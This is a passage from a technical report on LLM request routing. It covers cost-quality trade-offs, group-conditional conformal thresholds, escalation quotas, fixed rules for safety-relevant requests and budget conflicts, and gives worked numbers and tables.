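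RouteNLP's slices are easy to recognise because each request comes with its task type, but safety-relevant requests rarely come with a label. Suppose an operator set a floor for every request flagged by Zhang and colleagues' detector, and the detector was as accurate as it is on unfamiliar requests. Only about 3% of the flagged requests would be safety-relevant. If the rest were typical of other traffic, the cheap model would succeed on 88.8% of flagged requests and the strong model on 89.8%. Neither model could meet a floor of 0.95, and a floor of 0.88 would let the cheap model answer every flagged request.

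The operator also needs enough graded answers to tell whether a model meets the floor. If the floor is a 95% success rate on safety-relevant requests and the model's true rate is 98%, the operator needs roughly 260 graded answers to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the model meets it.

### Calibration within groups

The conformal approach can also set a separate threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on models that can decline to answer. They arranged questions in a hierarchy, from all questions down to levels of difficulty within a subject, and calibrated a threshold at each level with a Bonferroni correction. The system first checks a question against the threshold for its narrowest group. If the question fails, or the group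 has no valid threshold, the system tries the next broader group. If the question meets none of the thresholds, the model does not answer.

They set a maximum error rate of 10% and ran 500 trials on school science questions:

| Model | Questions answered, one threshold | Questions answered, group thresholds | Trials over the limit, one threshold | Trials over the limit, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
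| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Group thresholds kept the error rate under control, but the models answered far fewer questions. If a router sent the questions that Qwen3-4B left unanswered to a strong model at 25 times the price, group thresholds would raise the average cost from about 4.6 to 13.5 units per question. The researchers also defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, so they could group every question automatically, which an operator may not be able to do.

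Small groups are a weakness of this method. Salem and colleagues drop any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples, because even a perfect record in so small a group is weak evidence. With five groups, a 10% limit and their correction, even a group with no errors would need 44 examples. If one request in 200 is safety-relevant, a random sample would have to include about 8,800 requests to supply them. When the system drops a group, its questions fall under the broader threshold, so a rare group can get only the average guarantee that the method was meant to improve on.

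Separate thresholds can also make groups less equal. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) used survey data to study predictions meant to include the true answer 90% of the time. With one threshold, the rate ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% across the 12 groups. Separate thresholds raised the lowest group's rate to 92.5%, but also raised the rates of some groups already above the target, and the overall gap widened. Thresholds based on few examples were the least stable. Predictions changed most for the group with 45 calibration examples and hardly at all for the one with 355. Limiting how far each group's threshold could move reduced the largest change by almost two-thirds.

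### Escalation quotas and fixed rules

An equal quota sends the same share of every slice to the strong model. In the experiment by Hossen and colleagues, this lowered average accuracy only slightly but usually did not help the worst-served language. Koul describes another router with a related constraint, meant to keep energy savings from leaving some regions or language groups with worse service.

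Equal quotas suit slices that benefit about equally from the strong model. In the three-slice example, sending 5% of each slice to the strong model at random would use 4,750 of the 5,000 strong answers on routine requests, where they do no good, and leave about 190 safety failures a day. A higher quota for the safety slice would help, but to choose it the operator must estimate how much each slice gains. Once the quota is set, applying it requires no grading, but it does require a reliable label for each request and, in a live cascade, enough recent traffic in each slice to set a confidence threshold that sends the intended share to the strong model.

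A fixed rule sends every request with a certain label to the strong model, whatever the router's estimates or cost weight. Unlike a floor, it still works when the detector raises many false alarms. As calculated earlier, applying this rule with Zhang and colleagues' detector would cut safety failures from 200 to about 59 a day, at 4.3 times the cheap model's cost. The rule doesn't help with requests that the detector misses.

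A fixed rule also needs less data than a floor, because the operator can enforce it without continuously grading answers. This makes it the most practical option for very rare slices, but the operator still needs up-to-date evidence that the chosen model is better on those requests.

### Objectives that protect the worst slice

An operator can change the router's objective instead of adding limits to an average. The router could, for example, maximise the lowest success rate among the slices, which requires labelled slices and a reliable estimate of the success rate on each.

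*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) avoids labels and trains a router to decide when an AI judge should use slower reasoning. The router maximises its reward under the least favourable mix of requests within a set distance of the training mix, and keeps its cost within a limit under the most expensive such mix. This training is meant to help the router cope with changes in traffic, but it also gives more weight to requests on which the router does badly.

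The protection this gives a rare slice depends on the distance allowed, which the paper measures by Kullback–Leibler divergence. On the usual definition, a distance of 0.1 would let the safety slice grow from 0.5% of requests to about 6%. Covering a mix made up entirely of safety-relevant requests would require a distance of ln(1/0.005), or about 5.3. A distance that large would also allow many other unlikely mixes, which could make the router very cautious and expensive.

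### When the budget cannot meet every floor

Suppose the operator in the three-slice example sets floors of 0.95 for safety-relevant requests and 0.78 for hard reasoning. Meeting both floors would take 461 strong answers a day for safety-relevant requests and 3,600 for hard reasoning, at an average cost of 1.97 units per request. A budget of 1.5 units per request covers only 2,083 strong answers a day. The table shows how these would be distributed under different rules, assuming that the router always identifies a request's slice correctly and picks requests at random within each slice.

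| Rule | Strong answers, safety | Strong answers, hard reasoning | Safety failures a day | Hard reasoning failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quota for every slice | 10 | 94 | 196 | 1,341 |
| Maximise the lowest success rate | 187 | 1,896 | 129 | 1,160 |
| Minimise the largest gap from the strong model | 417 | 1,666 | 42 | 1,183 |
| Floors, with safety first | 461 | 1,622 | 25 | 1,188 |
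| Fixed rule for safety, the rest to hard reasoning | 500 | 1,583 | 10 | 1,192 |

Maximising the lowest success rate leaves 129 safety failures because it stops favouring the safety slice once that slice does as well as hard reasoning, at about 0.74. The strong model could reach 0.98 on safety but only 0.80 on hard reasoning. Comparing each slice's success rate with the strong model's rate on that slice corrects for this difference.

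Compared with maximising the lowest success rate, the fixed rule causes 32 more hard-reasoning failures a day but prevents 119 safety failures. A router that maximised average quality within the budget would make the same choice as the fixed rule if it knew the success rates and could recognise the slices, because a strong answer helps most on a safety-relevant request. Taberner-Miller's router has a similar objective and no floors for slices, so how well it protects a slice depends on its estimates.

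Quality floors alone do not determine what a router does when its budget runs out. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a router that distributes requests among copies of one model stored at different levels of precision. The router maximises the amount of text it produces while keeping the average quality loss for each class of requests within a set limit. If capacity is short, it may leave requests unanswered.

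In the three-slice example, with answers of equal length, such a rule would answer every routine request, about 2,720 hard ones and no safety-relevant ones. Safety-relevant requests cost the most to answer at their floor, so dropping them lets the rule answer more requests in the other slices. This would break no floor, because the floors cover only answered requests. An operator can prevent this by also setting a minimum share of requests to answer in each slice. Hu and colleagues' contracts set such a minimum for traffic as a whole.

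Other methods spend more when they face the same conflict. If no threshold passes Uddin and Bauer's calibration, their router sends nothing to the cheap model. In the example, this would cost 25 units per request. A fixed rule also overspends unless the operator caps it. With Zhang and colleagues' detector and a budget of 1.5 units, the money for strong answers would run out after about 15% of the day's flagged requests. If the router then sent the rest to the cheap model, there would still be about 178 safety failures a day.
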